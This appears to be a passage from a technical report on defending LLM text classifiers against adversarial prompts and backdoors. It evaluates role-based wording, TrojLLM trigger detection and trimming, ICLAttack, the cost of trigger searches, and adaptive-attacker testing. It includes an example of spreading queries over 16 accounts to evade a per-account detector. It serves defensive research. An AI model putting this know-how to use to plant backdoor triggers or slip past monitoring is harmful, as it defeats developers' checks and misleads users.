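The reminder made the simple attack more successful on this model, and slightly more successful on the two others that Chen and colleagues tested. Jev also became more vulnerable when its developer's question included a warning. Protective wording is easy for a customer to add, but it needs testing. Neither form of training removed a backdoor already in the model's weights, and the ASR stayed above 96% when the backdoor's trigger was present.

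### Giving the model a role

The PromptAttack paper suggests another change of wording. Xu and colleagues compare task-based descriptions, which state what to do, with role-based ones, which might tell the model that it is an expert in sentiment analysis. They write that role-based descriptions always give a lower ASR and could therefore serve as a defence. However, their detailed results for the ensemble attack, with no solved examples in the task description, show that the ASR is not always lower.

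| Model and test set | ASR with task-based description (%) | ASR with role-based description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, QQP | 7.46 | 31.75 |
| Llama2-7B, MNLI mismatched | 50.58 | 55.30 |
| GPT-3.5, SST-2 | 56.67 | 57.27 |
| GPT-3.5, RTE | 38.87 | 30.84 |

The paper's results include 48 such comparisons, covering both versions of PromptAttack, both models, all six test sets, and descriptions with and without solved examples. The role-based description had a lower ASR in 29 of them and a higher ASR in 19. It lowered the ASR by an average of 2.3 points on GPT-3.5, with the largest drops on RTE, but raised it by an average of 1.2 points on Llama2-7B. A role is therefore an unreliable defence, though a developer could easily try one on their own task.

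### Checking a prompt from someone else

Xue and colleagues propose detecting poisoned prompts by removing tokens and measuring how much accuracy falls on ordinary inputs. They expect a clean prompt to become much less accurate but a TrojLLM prompt to remain fairly accurate, because the attacker added tokens to a seed that already worked well. To repair a suspicious prompt, they suggest trimming it until its accuracy drops sharply. They report no test of either idea and give no threshold for the drop in accuracy.

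Their main results offer some support for the detector. They also measured the accuracy of the seed, which is what remains after the two added tokens are removed. On RoBERTa-large and GPT2-large, across five datasets, removing the tokens lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points and sometimes raised it. But the results don't show how much accuracy clean prompts lose when trimmed. A polite instruction with a few unnecessary words would also keep its accuracy, so the detector could flag many harmless prompts. Small drops are also hard to measure, since the standard error is about two percentage points with 200 labelled reviews and 90% accuracy.

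The repair, trimming the prompt back to its seed, looks much weaker because TrojLLM finds its trigger using the seed alone, so the trigger still works after the added tokens are gone. On RoBERTa-large, trimming would lower the average ASR over the five datasets only from 96.9% to 91.8%. Trimming would help more when the attacker had relied on a longer prompt to shorten the trigger. For a two-token trigger on AG's News, the ASR would fall from 94.4% to 70.3%. Xue and colleagues also mention pruning and distillation, but both change the model, which a customer with only query access can't do.

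Reading the prompt can catch a backdoor instruction, or an odd sentence that keeps appearing beside the same label in the examples. It is less useful for optimised prompts, which look like gibberish even when they are clean.

Testing accuracy on ordinary reviews will not reveal a good Trojan, so the developer has to add possible triggers to the reviews. Trying each of 50,000 tokens on ten reviews would take 500,000 queries, or about $8,500 at the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier. Testing every two-token trigger this way would take 25 billion queries.

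The developer can instead write a second prompt and compare the model's answers under the two prompts. This doubles the number of queries, but it can expose a Trojan even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. It would work well against ICLAttack, whose trigger had almost no effect with clean examples. It would often miss a trigger that also works with the second prompt, as TrojLLM's might. If the developer's own prompt is about as accurate as the downloaded one, using it alone is safer and takes half as many queries.

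### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, none of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection held up against attackers who adapted to them, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. A fair test therefore has to give the attacker a chance to respond to the defence. For a defence $D$, the figure that matters is

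$$\text{ASR}^*(D) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(D)} \text{ASR}(a, D)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(D)$ includes attacks designed with full knowledge of $D$. Any experiment tries only some of these attacks, so the highest ASR it measures is a lower limit on $\text{ASR}^*$.

Testing the film site's detector only on the 151-query search, which it stops at query 11, would overstate how well it works. If the detector kept a separate memory for each account, the publicist could spread the same search over 16 accounts and never reach ten matches on any of them. A shared memory would prevent this, so the developers should next test an attack prepared on a surrogate model. Lee and colleagues tested their detector against OARS, which adapts its queries to avoid similarity checks. But OARS was a response to earlier detectors, so a harder test would let the attacker also disguise the pattern in the probabilities.

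The same test should measure how much the defense hinders honest users, because a service that rejects every query has an ASR of zero. For the film site, the test traffic should include fans who post nearly identical praise, visitors who revise their reviews, and a developer who runs the same 32 examples through hundreds of prompts.
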